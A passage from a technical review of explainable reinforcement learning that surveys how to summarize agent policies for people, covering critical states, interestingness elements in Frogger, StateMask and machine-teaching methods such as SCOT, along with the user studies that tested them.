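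Sixty people took part, twenty for each presentation of the policies: ten critical states, about ten random states, or one minute of continuous driving.

Each participant rated both policies and said how likely they would be to take control in each of several traffic scenes, seven of which were critical.

Participants who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to say they would take control from B than from A (p = 0.001). Those who had seen random states or continuous driving showed no significant difference. Ratings of trust leaned the same way but not significantly, except that people who saw the critical states agreed significantly more with A's critical states than with B's (p = 0.01). Two of B's critical states were visibly unnecessary, and on average its critical states showed simpler driving situations than A's.

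Participants who had seen critical states were also less likely than the other two groups to take control from either policy. Huang and colleagues present this as greater trust, which is good when the policy can handle the scene. But B failed in at least two of the seven scenes, where participants should have taken over. The analysis combined all seven, so it can't show whether people intervened in the right ones. They may have been able to tell which policy was worse and still trusted it too much. The study also compared only one pair of policies, so the result may depend on how revealing B's ten examples were.

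### A good record with senseless critical states

Huang and colleagues leave open whether people should trust a policy that drives very well in training but has critical states that make no sense. They suspect people should not, because the policy probably doesn't understand the task and will fail in situations outside its training. If a policy treats slowing down as critical when there is plenty of room ahead, it may be reacting to a feature that only happened to be useful in the simulator.

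A less worrying explanation is also possible: the agent may badly misjudge actions that it almost never takes. Soft actor-critic learns the policy and the Q-values in parallel, and the critical states in the driving study came from the Q-values, so these errors could make the critical states look absurd while the driving is fine. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, found something like this in a Pong agent that won nearly every point. They scored the importance of each situation by the gap between the agent's most and least likely actions, and these scores seemed to be too low for some situations. So a poor set of critical states can accompany excellent play, at least in familiar conditions. To test the hunch, researchers would need to compare many policies with good records and see whether those with senseless critical states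 fail more often in new conditions.

### Critical moments and dangerous ones

Grushin and colleagues checked the scores against a measure they call true criticality. They ran the game from a given moment, replaced the agent's next n actions with random ones, and recorded how much reward it lost on average. When only one action is random and the agent otherwise always takes its best action, this loss is the quantity that max minus mean estimates from the Q-values. However, they tested versions of max minus min, and found only a weak, noisy relationship with the measured losses.

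The scores were still somewhat useful as a warning. In Beamrider, a shooting game, Grushin and colleagues looked at the score just before each death. It was in the top 5% of all scores for 22% of one agent's deaths and 47% of another's. Both figures are well above the 5% expected by chance, but a supervisor who watched only the top-scoring moments would have missed more than half of each agent's deaths.

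A perfect estimate wouldn't solve this problem, because criticality and danger are different. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) gives two driving examples. When a car follows another at a safe distance with traffic on both sides, the state is critical because the only good action is to hold its speed, but it isn't dangerous. The state just before an unavoidable crash is very dangerous, but it isn't critical because all actions are about equally bad.

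They used max minus mean to guide an automated search for failures of a highway driving agent. The failures it found had only a slightly larger share of unsafe moments than those found by a search guided by the distance to the car ahead. A classifier trained on human labels of dangerous states did better, raising the median share from 21% to 32% in one scenario. To learn where an agent will crash, people may therefore need to see states from shortly before the critical choice, or states that someone other than the agent has judged dangerous.

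*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) finds critical states without using the agent's Q-values. Its method trains one network to predict the total reward from a recording and another to mark the few states needed for that prediction. The predictions were about as accurate without the unmarked states, but much less accurate without the marked ones.

### Later experiments with people

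Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, also studied when people take control, but their task had clear right answers, which the earlier driving study lacked. They built a highway agent that drove well in three lanes but used a crude policy in the leftmost one, where it kept repeating a single action. The 160 participants watched five episodes, then saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take over. Those who had seen a summary optimized to make the agent's actions predictable did better than those who had seen a low-scoring summary (p = 0.02). The study did not compare this method with critical states, so it doesn't show which works better. It does show that a summary can help people find a weak spot even if its scenes aren't selected for high stakes.

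In one study, showing people critical states did not help them recognize how an agent would behave from a starting point it wasn't trained on. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, trained an agent to reach a goal from one room of a four-room grid world. They showed people ten recordings that contained the agent's lowest-entropy states, then asked which of three videos showed the same agent starting in another room, where it usually failed. Only 15% chose correctly, while guessing would give 33%. One of the wrong videos showed an agent that always succeeded, so the recordings may have led people to expect success. When the recordings began in a wider range of places, 36% chose correctly. Each group had only ten people, and there was no significant difference on a second task, in which people predicted whether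 the agent would succeed or fail.

Huang later worked with the same group on *Explaining robot policies* (Watkins, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which recommends showing critical states when there are many possible states to cover. When a robot will face conditions unlike its training, the paper recommends showing states that the robot does not normally visit.

### High entropy as the sign of a critical state

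In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the reverse of the entropy rule in language models that answer questions by searching the web. At each of 294 states, they sampled different actions from the agent and measured how much the final reward varied. More than half of the states made almost no difference, while about 10% had a large effect. These high-impact states had significantly higher entropy than the others, whereas Huang and colleagues look for critical states where entropy is low.

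The two results are compatible because they define importance differently. Huang and colleagues compare the best action with all available actions, including ones the agent would never take, while Shen and colleagues consider only actions the agent might choose. If a car always brakes at a red light, the state is critical by the first standard, since most alternatives are terrible, but unimportant by the second, since resampling the car's action always produces braking. Training also matters, because a maximum-entropy agent spreads its probability over several actions when the choice makes little difference, but a language model may do so because of uncertainty about which action is right.

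In *DIVER*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions into movements. The sampled movements were much alike while the arm moved through empty space and varied more just before it grasped an object. The low-entropy states show a supervisor what such a robot does consistently. The moment before the grasp, when the robot could make any of several movements, is a better time to be ready to intervene.

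## Interestingness elements: selecting for frequency, uncertainty and surprise

Some moments are worth watching because an agent always does the same thing in them, and others because its actions vary. Pedro Sequeira and Melinda Gervasio built summaries that can include both kinds in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Their program keeps statistics on the agent's whole history and searches them for several kinds of notable situation, which they call interestingness elements, instead of ranking all states by one score.

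The program counts how often the agent visited each state, n(s), how often it took each action there, n(s, a), and how often each next state followed, n(s, a, s′). It also uses the agent's Q-values and treats the highest one in each state as that state's value, V(s).

### What each element picks out

Frequent and infrequent situations are the states with the highest and lowest n(s). A clip of a frequent situation shows part of the agent's routine. An infrequent situation is harder to interpret because viewers can't tell from the clip whether the agent explored it too little, it is rare in the game, or the agent did badly there early on and has avoided it ever since.

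Certain and uncertain executions depend on how evenly the agent spreads its actions in a state:

ξ(s) = −Σₐ p(a|s) ln p(a|s) / ln N, where p(a|s) = n(s, a)/n(s)

N is the number of actions, and the measure is entropy, rescaled so that 0 means the agent always took the same action and 1 means it took all of them equally often. A clip of a low-entropy state shows something the agent does reliably, and a clip of a high-entropy state shows where it may need more training or help. Sequeira and Gervasio's counts include the training period, when the agent was still experimenting, so a state that it met mostly in early training can look uncertain even if the finished policy always takes the same action there. They included training to catch situations that were hard to learn, but viewers could easily mistake such a clip for a sign that the agent is still uncertain.

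A state is a local minimum if none of the states observed to follow it has a lower value, and a local maximum if none has a higher value. Maxima show what the agent has learned to aim for, and minima show how it copes with a bad position. The program can also treat the observed transitions as a graph, search for a likely path from a minimum to a high-valued maximum, and show the whole path as one longer clip.

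The framework has other elements that Sequeira and Gervasio did not test on people. Uncertain transitions apply the evenness formula to the next state instead of the action, so a clip shows how the agent copes when the same move can lead to different places. Prediction outliers are the closest thing to surprise. They are the state-action pairs with an unusually high or low average value of

r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a),

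which is the difference between how well an action turned out and how well the agent expected it to turn out. Other elements pick out unusual rewards, states that the agent has not visited for a long time, and contradictory goals, which are local maxima that do not appear on the designer's own list of goals.

### Six steps in Frogger

Sequeira and Gervasio used the game Frogger, in which a player moves a frog across a busy road and then over a river, jumping on logs, to reach a lilypad. The numbers in this short episode are invented.

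| Step | Situation | Visits | Up / down / left / right (%) | Evenness | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On the bottom strip | 9,000 | 70 / 0 / 15 / 15 | 0.59 | 2,900 |
| 2 | On the road, free lane ahead | 21,000 | 80 / 5 / 10 / 5 | 0.51 | 3,100 |
| 3 | On the road, between two cars | 700 | 30 / 20 / 25 / 25 | 0.99 | 3,200 |
| 4 | On the grass, log just ahead | 6,500 | 97 / 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.12 | 3,900 |
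| 5 | On a log near the left edge | 90 | 60 / 10 / 0 / 30 | 0.65 | 4,100 |
| 6 | On a log below a lilypad | 3,000 | 90 / 0 / 5 / 5 | 0.28 | 4,900 |

Each element picks a different step. Step 2 is the most frequent situation and step 5 the least frequent. The agent is least certain at step 3 and most certain at step 4. Step 1 is a local minimum because no situation that can follow it has a lower value, and step 6 is a local maximum. The steps in between are neither, because from each one the frog can either get closer to the lilypad or lose a life and start again. The sequence element would show all six steps in order.

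If a fatal mistake at either step 3 or step 6 has a Q-value of 2,700, HIGHLIGHTS would rank step 6 above step 3, because the gap in Q-values would be 2,200 at step 6 and 500 at step 3.

### Three agents with different problems

For their user study, Sequeira and Gervasio trained three Frogger agents. The optimized agent saw cars at a moderate distance and reached level 4.6 on average. The high-vision agent saw cars from more than twice as far away. This made it so cautious on the road that it often ran out of moves, and it reached level 2.0 on average. The fear-water agent lost 10,000 points for dying in the river but gained only 5,000 for reaching a lilypad. It learned to stay out of the water and never got past level 1.

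The search for contradictory goals exposed the fear-water agent's badly designed reward before anyone watched a clip. It flagged all three of that agent's local maxima and none of the other agents'. The situation that the fear-water agent valued most had water ahead, a car behind and the edge of the screen to one side. A clip of this situation might have helped viewers spot the fault, but the study did not include this element.

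The researchers recruited 82 people online and analyzed the answers of 77, after removing those who failed most of a quiz on the rules or finished in under six minutes. They compared eleven kinds of summary. Six used a single element and three combined opposites, such as frequent and infrequent situations. Each of these nine had four clips of about five seconds. Of the other two, one had a clip for each of the six elements and one showed a single sequence. Every participant saw six of the eleven kinds, always with the three agents side by side. The instructions called the agents "players" so that people would take them for humans.

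Participants chose from four regions of the screen to say where each agent spent its time and where it needed practice. They also rated whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. Sequeira and Gervasio compared the answers with records of 2,000 games per agent, using a measure that is 0 when two distributions match and 1 when they differ completely. The first three columns of numbers below show the errors about where each agent needed practice, and the last two show the errors in how people rated the agents relative to each other.

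| Clips | Practice: optimized | Practice: high-vision | Practice: fear-water | Advanced levels | Needs help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
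| Frequent and infrequent | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of each | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Sequence | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

No single element worked for every agent and every question. Clips of frequent situations gave people an accurate idea of which agents could reach advanced levels, but a very poor idea of which ones needed help. Clips of certain executions helped people compare the agents well on both ratings, but misled them about where the high-vision agent needed practice. The mixture of frequent and infrequent situations did best across these questions.

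More variety did not always help. People were least confident after seeing one clip of each kind, and Sequeira and Gervasio think the mixture confused them. They describe the mixture's results as poor overall, which seems a little harsh because, averaged over the three agents, it gave the second most accurate picture of where the agents spent their time. People were most confident after seeing the single sequence, which also let them compare the agents fairly well.

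The high errors for the fear-water agent come partly from the answer key, which measured the need for practice by counting deaths in each region. This agent never died in the river because it never entered it, so a participant who correctly saw that it needed to practice jumping onto logs would have been marked wrong. The key also left out lives lost by running out of moves, which made up 3,027 of the high-vision agent's 4,326 losses. The kind of summary significantly changed both ratings of every agent (p < 0.01), but the researchers did not test whether any kind was significantly more accurate than another.

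### Agents that never see the same screen twice

Counting visits works in this version of Frogger because the agent sees only the nearest object in each of four directions. An agent that learns from raw images may never see exactly the same state twice. *IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) adapted the framework to such agents with seven scores, each calculated at every step on a scale from −1 to 1.

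A familiarity score replaces the visit count. Several networks each predict the next state, and the more they disagree, the less familiar the situation is. Incongruity measures surprise by comparing the previous state's value with the reward that followed and the value of the new state. The other scores cover the state's value, how fast that value is rising or falling, confidence in the choice of action, riskiness, and randomness in the environment. Some of these scores need internal models that many agents lack. Of the three agents in the experiments, only Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, supported all seven scores.

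Hopper's behavior also showed that low confidence is not always a sign of trouble. Its confidence in controlling the foot joint rose as it prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, when moving the foot has little effect.

The scores were more informative in a StarCraft II battle. The agent usually sent its aircraft to attack the enemy headquarters, which had no defense against them. In one recording, its confidence in using the aircraft suddenly dropped, and they turned back to help the ground troops. In Breakout, where a bouncing ball destroys a wall of bricks, the researchers grouped 1,000 recordings by their average scores. One group contained 70 recordings of the agent breaking through at the sides so that the ball destroyed the wall from above. Another contained 63 recordings of the agent losing a life in the same way. A summary could show one clip from each group and the group's size,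 which would preserve the frequency information that most selection rules discard. However, the sizes depend on the number of groups. The researchers used five as an illustration, but their statistical criterion favored 14. They did not test any of these methods on people.

### Learning which steps decide the outcome

An unusual step, or one that surprises the agent, need not affect how the episode ends. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, looked for the steps that do by interfering with the agent. They trained a second network, the mask, which looks at each state and either leaves the agent's action alone or replaces it with a different, random one. The mask learns to minimize

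|η(π) − η(π̄)|,

where η(π̄) is the agent's expected total reward and η(π) is its expected total reward with the mask in place. A mask that never intervened would achieve this trivially, so the training also pushes it to randomize many steps. The steps that it still leaves alone should be the ones that matter. In Pong, for example, the mask can safely randomize the agent's moves while the ball travels away from it.

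A gap in Q-values is the agent's estimate of how much reward a bad action would lose, while masking measures what happens when the action actually changes. The Pac-Man agent described earlier has Q-values that miss the danger of ghosts. When it is about to walk into one, a random action would often save it and raise the total reward. Because the mask must avoid raising the total reward as well as lowering it, it should learn not to randomize this step, which marks the step as decisive. The mask can also randomize many steps in one episode, whereas a Q-value assumes a single changed action. In principle, masking could therefore reveal a habit whose individual steps matter little but whose combined effect is large.

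Causal influence also differs from prediction. EDGE, as Saulières describes it, predicts an episode's final reward and reports the steps that matter most. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* also looks for states that predict the total reward. In Pong, the moment after the paddle misses the ball perfectly predicts a lost point, but by then no action can prevent it.

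Across ten games, the masked agents' total reward differed from the original by 5.2% on average and 15% at most. Cheng and colleagues also used the scores to choose which 10% of steps to attack. In Pong, attacks guided by StateMask cut the agent's win rate by 85 percentage points, compared with 63 for EDGE and 36 for a score based on gaps in Q-values. In Connect 4, StateMask led EDGE by only two points. Another baseline cut the Pong win rate by 0.4 points. Cheng and colleagues attribute this baseline to HIGHLIGHTS and to Huang and colleagues' critical states, but it ranks states by V(s) alone, which neither method does, so its poor result is not evidence against them.

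There is less evidence that these steps help people. Cheng and colleagues showed 41 participants, many of them familiar with the field, videos with the critical steps marked by different methods. StateMask's choices best matched the intuition of 71% of participants when the agent was nearly optimal and 59% when it was weaker. This measures agreement with what people already expected, so a method could score worse for finding something surprising. StateMask may also miss a good step and a bad step in the same episode if their effects on the reward cancel out.

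Researchers usually judge such methods by randomizing the steps that each one marks as critical. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a larger change in performance means a more faithful explanation. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025), which applies masks to agents that learn together, reports a 15% drop in reward in Pong and a highway task, against 13% for EDGE and 12% for StateMask. By this standard, that is a small improvement. But the paper also treats smaller drops as a sign that its agents are robust. It can't count both large and small drops in the method's favor, because a large drop may mean either that the method found the right steps or that the agent is fragile. Only a comparison on the same agent can separate the two.

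### Typical moments or extreme ones

When a summary has only four clips, each unusual moment takes the place of an ordinary one, and viewers may mistake the unusual behavior for normal. The Frogger participants underrated the optimized agent when they saw only its minima or its uncertain moments. But viewers may learn little from ordinary behavior, such as the car driving on an empty highway.

The study gives some support to both views. Frequent situations alone were much more useful than infrequent ones alone for judging where agents needed practice, but adding infrequent ones made people more accurate still. Frogger probably makes ordinary clips unusually informative, because the frog is nearly always close to a car or the water. Clips of frequent situations on an empty highway would show much less. The usefulness of a clip also depends on the agent's fault. The high-vision agent's main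 problem was that it dawdled, a routine behavior with no dramatic moment to select.

Four clips of an agent's most frequent states are not a representative sample either, because they can't show how it divides its time. People who saw such clips were badly wrong about where the high-vision agent spent its time (an error of 0.55), while those who saw its uncertain moments were almost exactly right (0.04).

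Numbers can convey frequency more briefly than clips can. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding performance figures to a summary, along with short descriptions of what each clip is meant to show. Viewers would learn more about the high-vision agent's dawdling from reading that it ran out of moves 3,027 times in 2,000 games than from watching another five-second clip. Most of the clips could then show unusual moments, with one or two ordinary ones for comparison, although the study didn't test such a summary.

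## Machine teaching: examples chosen to reveal what a robot is trying to achieve

Someone who sees a self-driving car squeeze in front of another car can infer that it puts progress ahead of keeping its distance, and that it will probably drive aggressively on other roads too. Machine teaching uses this kind of inference to build policy summaries. A program models how a viewer would infer the agent's reward function from its behavior, then picks the examples that would lead the viewer to the correct one. The viewer can then use the reward function to predict what the agent will do in situations the summary leaves out.

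Inferring a reward function from behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Engineers normally use it to let a robot learn a goal from a person's demonstrations. Here the robot gives the demonstrations and the person infers the goal.

### Choosing scenes for a modeled viewer

The year before the study of critical states, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, developed this approach for a simulated car. They write the car's reward as a weighted sum of features:

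R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₅φ₅

The five features are closeness to the other car, acceleration, departure from the starting speed, turning, and distance from the goal. The weights determine how the car trades them off. A cautious car, for example, has a large negative weight on closeness.

The modeled viewer knows the features but not the weights. It begins with many candidate sets of weights and updates their probabilities after each scene by Bayes' rule:

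P(w | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(ξ₁ | w) · … · P(ξₙ | w)

Here ξᵢ is the path the car takes in scene i, and P(ξᵢ | w) is how likely the viewer would think that path was if the weights were w. The program searches 21,216 highway scenes for the one that most increases the probability of the true weights. It adds that scene to the summary and repeats the search until it has ten scenes or no other scene increases that probability. It avoids empty roads because cautious and pushy cars drive the same way on them.

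The choice of scenes depends on how precisely the viewer is assumed to reason. A viewer who uses exact inference rules out all weights for which the car's path is not optimal. Under this assumption, a single scene was enough to identify the car's weights, because every other candidate would have produced at least a slightly different path. A computer can use such small differences, but a person would have to notice a slight change in a curve and know which weights would cause it.

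Huang and colleagues therefore modeled less precise viewers. Let d be the distance between the path shown and the best path under some candidate weights. A viewer with deterministic updating rules out those weights only if d is greater than a tolerance τ. A viewer with probabilistic updating never rules out any weights, but multiplies their probability by e^(−λd), so they become less likely as the distance grows. There are three ways to measure d:

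- **Reward:** how much less reward the path shown would earn than the best path, according to the candidate weights.
- **Euclidean:** how far apart the two paths are on average.
- **Strategy:** zero if both paths follow the same broad strategy, such as merging behind the other car, and infinite if they don't.

These choices give six combinations but only five distinct viewers, because both kinds of updating have the same effect with the strategy distance. Probabilistic updating with the reward distance is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL, a standard algorithm for learning from imperfect demonstrations. Huang and colleagues set τ and λ mainly so that the program would show as many different scenes as possible. They did not measure how precisely people judge paths.

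### Which viewer model worked

In the experiment, 191 people watched scenes chosen for exact inference or for one of the five approximate viewers, and 161 passed an attention check. They then saw six new scenes, predicted which of four paths the car would take in each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their score went up by that rating if they were correct and down by it if they were wrong.

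Scenes chosen for the viewer with deterministic updating and Euclidean distance worked best, significantly better than the scene chosen for exact inference (p = 0.025). This viewer was picked as the best of five after the results were in, so the p-value is weaker evidence than it appears. Scenes chosen for most of the other approximate viewers did little better than the scene chosen for exact inference. The reward distance did worst on average, but the differences between distances were not quite significant (p = 0.07). Huang and colleagues suggest that people judge paths more by how they look than by the reward they would earn. The number of scenes made almost no difference (a correlation of 0.03).

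However, scenes chosen using the best viewer model did not lead to significantly higher scores than random scenes. Another 28 people who watched eight random scenes scored only a little lower (p = 0.23). The single scene chosen for exact inference seemed worse than random scenes.

Part of the explanation is that people who had seen the car merge ahead of another car, but never behind one, tended to think that it always merged ahead. When the right answer was to merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merges. The models do not predict this mistake. A viewer reasoning about weights would understand that the same car might merge ahead when it has room and behind when it does not, and in the deterministic models a genuine example can never make the true weights less likely.

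Huang and colleagues therefore made the program cover every driving strategy. They divided the scenes into four types (merging, following a car, being tailgated, and driving without interaction), each with two strategies. Once further scenes barely improved the modeled viewer's inference, the program added examples of any strategies it had not yet shown. With this addition, scenes chosen for the best viewer model significantly outperformed the original random scenes (p = 0.049), but random scenes that covered every strategy did not (p = 0.159). The first result is barely significant and uncorrected for multiple comparisons, but it suggests that people need both coverage and well-chosen scenes.

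### How much does the robot mind mud?

Viewers who see both strategies learn that the car switches between them, but to predict its choice they also need to know when it switches. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) illustrates this with a delivery robot that moves around a grid and tries to avoid both mud and unnecessary steps.

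Suppose the direct route through each of two mazes crosses one patch of mud. In the first maze, the detour around the mud is two steps longer, and the robot takes it. In the second, the detour is four steps longer, and the robot crosses the mud. Let m be the penalty for crossing a patch, measured in steps.

| Extra steps to go around | What the robot does | What the viewer can infer |
|---|---|---|
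| 2 | Goes around | m is at least 2 |
| 4 | Crosses the mud | m is at most 4 |
| 6 | Crosses the mud | m is at most 6, which adds nothing |

The mud penalty m is therefore between two and four steps. A viewer can predict that the robot will cross the mud if the way around is five steps longer, but can't predict what it will do if the way around is three steps longer, because it would cross if m were 2.5 and go around if m were 3.5. Watching the robot make that choice would halve the range.

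A three-step detour is impossible on this grid because the robot moves only up, down, left or right, so any two routes between the same squares differ by an even number of steps. If the robot never has to cross more than one patch, it behaves the same way for every m between 2 and 4, and the viewer needs no more examples. But suppose the direct route crosses two patches and the way around is six steps longer. Crossing now costs 2m, so the robot will go around only if m is greater than 3, and a viewer who knows only that m is between 2 and 4 can't predict its route. (Lee and colleagues set the true cost at exactly 3, which would make this choice a tie.) Whether two examples are enough therefore depends on the situations the viewer will have to predict.

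### SCOT: covering every constraint

A policy's behavioral equivalence class contains every combination of weights under which the policy is optimal. Examples can never identify the exact weights, because doubling every weight, for instance, would leave every choice unchanged. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) therefore define a set of examples as complete if it leads the learner to any combination of weights in that class.

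Each action the agent takes puts a constraint on the weights. If it chooses action a in state s when it could have chosen b, then

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0,

where μ(s, a) lists how much of each feature the agent can expect to accumulate if it takes action a and then follows its policy. The mud example works the same way if we compare whole routes. Going around adds two steps and avoids one patch, so 2w_step − w_mud ≥ 0. If w_step is −1, then w_mud is −2 or lower, which is the first row of the table. Geometrically, the constraint divides the space of possible weights in two and keeps one side, called a half-space. The behavioral equivalence class is the region where all the half-spaces overlap.

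Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), looks for a small set of examples that covers all these constraints:

1. Find the agent's optimal policy and calculate the expected features for each action in each state.
2. Convert these into the half-space constraints that define the policy's equivalence class.
3. Remove redundant constraints, such as m ≤ 6 when m ≤ 4 is already on the list.
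4. Generate paths from every possible starting state and record which constraints each path demonstrates.
5. Add the path that covers the most remaining constraints, and repeat until none are left.

The last step is fast but doesn't always find the smallest possible set. An older method by Cakmak and Lopes chooses examples that shrink the estimated volume of the weights that are still possible. This fails when two actions in a state are equally good. If the examples include both, the learner knows that their values are equal, which reduces the possible weights to a flat slice with zero volume. The method then stops because the volume can't shrink further, even though the slice may contain many different rewards.

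Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random grid worlds with eight features, using single actions as examples. The most thorough version of the volume method took nearly three hours and chose about eight examples on average. An IRL program that learned from these examples picked a wrong action in 19% of states. SCOT took about a second and chose about 17 examples, and the program that learned from those picked a wrong action in 0.7% of states.

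SCOT's guarantee applies to the environment for which SCOT calculated the constraints. If that environment never has two patches of mud on the same route, a complete set of examples can still leave the six-step question unanswered.

Learners can infer more if they know that a teacher picked the examples. If a robot would walk ten extra steps to avoid mud, a good teacher would probably show a ten-step detour. A viewer who sees only a two-step detour therefore has some evidence that the robot's aversion to mud is weaker. Brown and Niekum built a learner that makes this kind of inference by estimating how well the examples would teach each candidate reward. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned more efficiently from SCOT's examples than a standard program that treated them as ordinary behavior. The extra inference is valid only if the teacher chooses examples for how well they teach.

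### The most informative examples can be hard to learn from

SCOT prioritizes examples that contain a lot of information. A path that goes around one patch of mud and later crosses another can establish both limits on m, so SCOT would choose it over two simpler paths. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) tested whether people learn well from such examples.

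In their first study, 54 people watched two or three demonstrations in each of three grid games, then tried to steer the agent along its best path in new mazes. The researchers explained which features affected the reward but disguised objects such as mud as plain shapes, so that people could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants who had seen SCOT's examples found the best path 61% of the time, compared with 65% for moderately informative examples and 67% for the least informative ones. The differences were not significant, but there was no sign of the advantage the theory predicts. Participants also tended to rate SCOT's examples as less informative than the others.

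A second study, with 108 people, tested scaffolding, a teaching technique that supports learners while a task is still too hard for them. Here it meant showing easy examples before harder ones. Scaffolding had no effect on overall scores, and going from hard to easy worked just as well. On the most difficult tests, people who had seen only highly informative examples found the best path 46% of the time, compared with 34% for those who had progressed from easy to hard. A simpler change, making consecutive mazes look alike and removing irrelevant objects, was more successful. The score on difficult tests was 45% with this change, compared with 31% when the researchers did the opposite.

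### Using the viewer's current expectations

In 2022, Lee and colleagues tried to choose examples to correct what a viewer was likely to believe at each stage. SCOT compares the agent's path with alternatives in which the agent takes one different action and then follows its usual policy. If a robot's policy is to cross mud, one alternative might be to step aside, come back and cross the mud anyway, which few people would expect. Someone who has just seen the robot go around a patch is more likely to expect it to go around the next one, even if that takes four extra steps. Lee and colleagues call this expected path a counterfactual.

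Their program samples several sets of weights that the viewer might still believe and works out the path each one predicts. It then finds the example in which the robot's actual path would rule out the largest share of the viewer's possible beliefs. It adds that example to the summary, updates the set of possible beliefs, and repeats. In the mud example, the crossing is a good second choice because it contradicts anyone who now thinks the robot avoids mud at all costs.

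The researchers recruited 216 people and analyzed the results of 212. They compared counterfactuals with the 2021 method and also tested introducing features gradually, first mud and steps, then charging stations and steps, then all three together. The table shows how often people in each group found the best path.

| Alternatives used to choose examples | Features introduced gradually | Easy tests | Difficult tests | All tests |
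|---|---|---|---|---|
| One different action | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| One different action | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Viewer's likely expectations | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Viewer's likely expectations | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Counterfactuals had no significant effect overall. With them, the average score was higher on difficult tests (44% versus 37%) but lower on easy tests (83% versus 90%). The entire drop on easy tests came from the group that was not introduced to the features gradually. The group that received both techniques had the highest overall score, but its lead was not significant and its participants reported the most mental effort.

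In theory, all four sets of examples narrowed the possible weights equally, so something else must have caused the gap between 75% and 91% on the easy tests. A measure based only on the remaining weights cannot capture that cause. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few counterfactual examples may have differed too much from what people expected.

### Testing viewers and correcting their mistakes

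*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) uses tests to find out what people have learned, which the program in the 2022 study could only predict. The newer program keeps a large sample of beliefs the viewer might hold, with a probability for each. After every example or test answer, it lowers the probability of beliefs that don't fit. For example, if someone predicts that the robot will take a four-step detour around a single patch of mud, they probably think the robot treats mud as worse than four steps. If that is wrong, the program shows them the correct path and another example of the same trade-off, then tests them again. If they are still wrong, it continues with tests and feedback until they get it right.

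The experiment compared three groups of 68 people in two grid games. One group saw only examples, another also had tests with feedback, and the third had the full method. The median number of examples and tests combined was the same in all three groups. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less reward a participant's path would earn than the robot's best path. Average regret was 0.42 with examples only, 0.29 with tests and feedback added, and 0.24 with the full method, a 43% reduction from examples only (p = 0.027). Most of that reduction came from the harder game.

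This is a much clearer success than the earlier studies, but it may be partly due to practice. People predicted paths in the tests during teaching, as they did in the final tests, while those who saw only examples did not get this practice. The middle group, which received no extra examples aimed at its mistakes, still showed most of the improvement, although its result did not differ significantly from either of the others. The method also had no significant effect on how well people felt they understood the robot, which is another reason not to rely on such ratings.

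Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, added wrong paths based on common mistakes from the earlier research. One group had to explain what was wrong with these paths and correct them. A second group predicted the paths as usual but explained their answers, and a control group only predicted them. The groups did not differ significantly, either immediately or a day later. With 39 participants, the study could easily have missed a real benefit, and Narayan estimates that each group would need at least 20 people and perhaps 40. Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 reasoned mainly about rewards and penalties, as these methods assume people do.

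A program's model of a person's beliefs can become outdated if the person learns from other sources. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, studied this problem with the roles reversed, so that people taught a robot. In simulations, the robot needed about half as many rounds when a teacher knew exactly what it believed as when it chose its own questions. When four teachers took turns without seeing each other's lessons, they lost part of this advantage because they taught things the robot already knew. Something similar could happen if a robot chooses examples for a person who has also watched it at work.

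### When the viewer doesn't know the relevant features

All these methods assume that the agent's reward is a weighted sum of features that the viewer knows. The weighted sum is not much of a restriction in itself because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the features can be as complicated as necessary. But the more complicated they are, the less likely an ordinary viewer is to know them.

Examples can mislead a viewer who doesn't know everything the robot is rewarded for. In Lee and colleagues' version, the delivery robot loses 3 points for crossing mud and 1 for each step, but gains 3.5 for using a charging station. Suppose the way around a patch of mud is six steps longer but passes a station. The robot goes around, because the detour loses it a net 2.5 points and crossing would lose it 3. A viewer who doesn't know about charging will conclude that crossing mud is at least as bad as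 taking six extra steps. If the same viewer has also seen the robot cross mud to avoid a four-step detour, no single penalty for mud can explain both examples, so the viewer can at least tell that something is missing. A viewer who has seen only the six-step detour can't tell, and will expect long detours in places where the robot will go straight through the mud.

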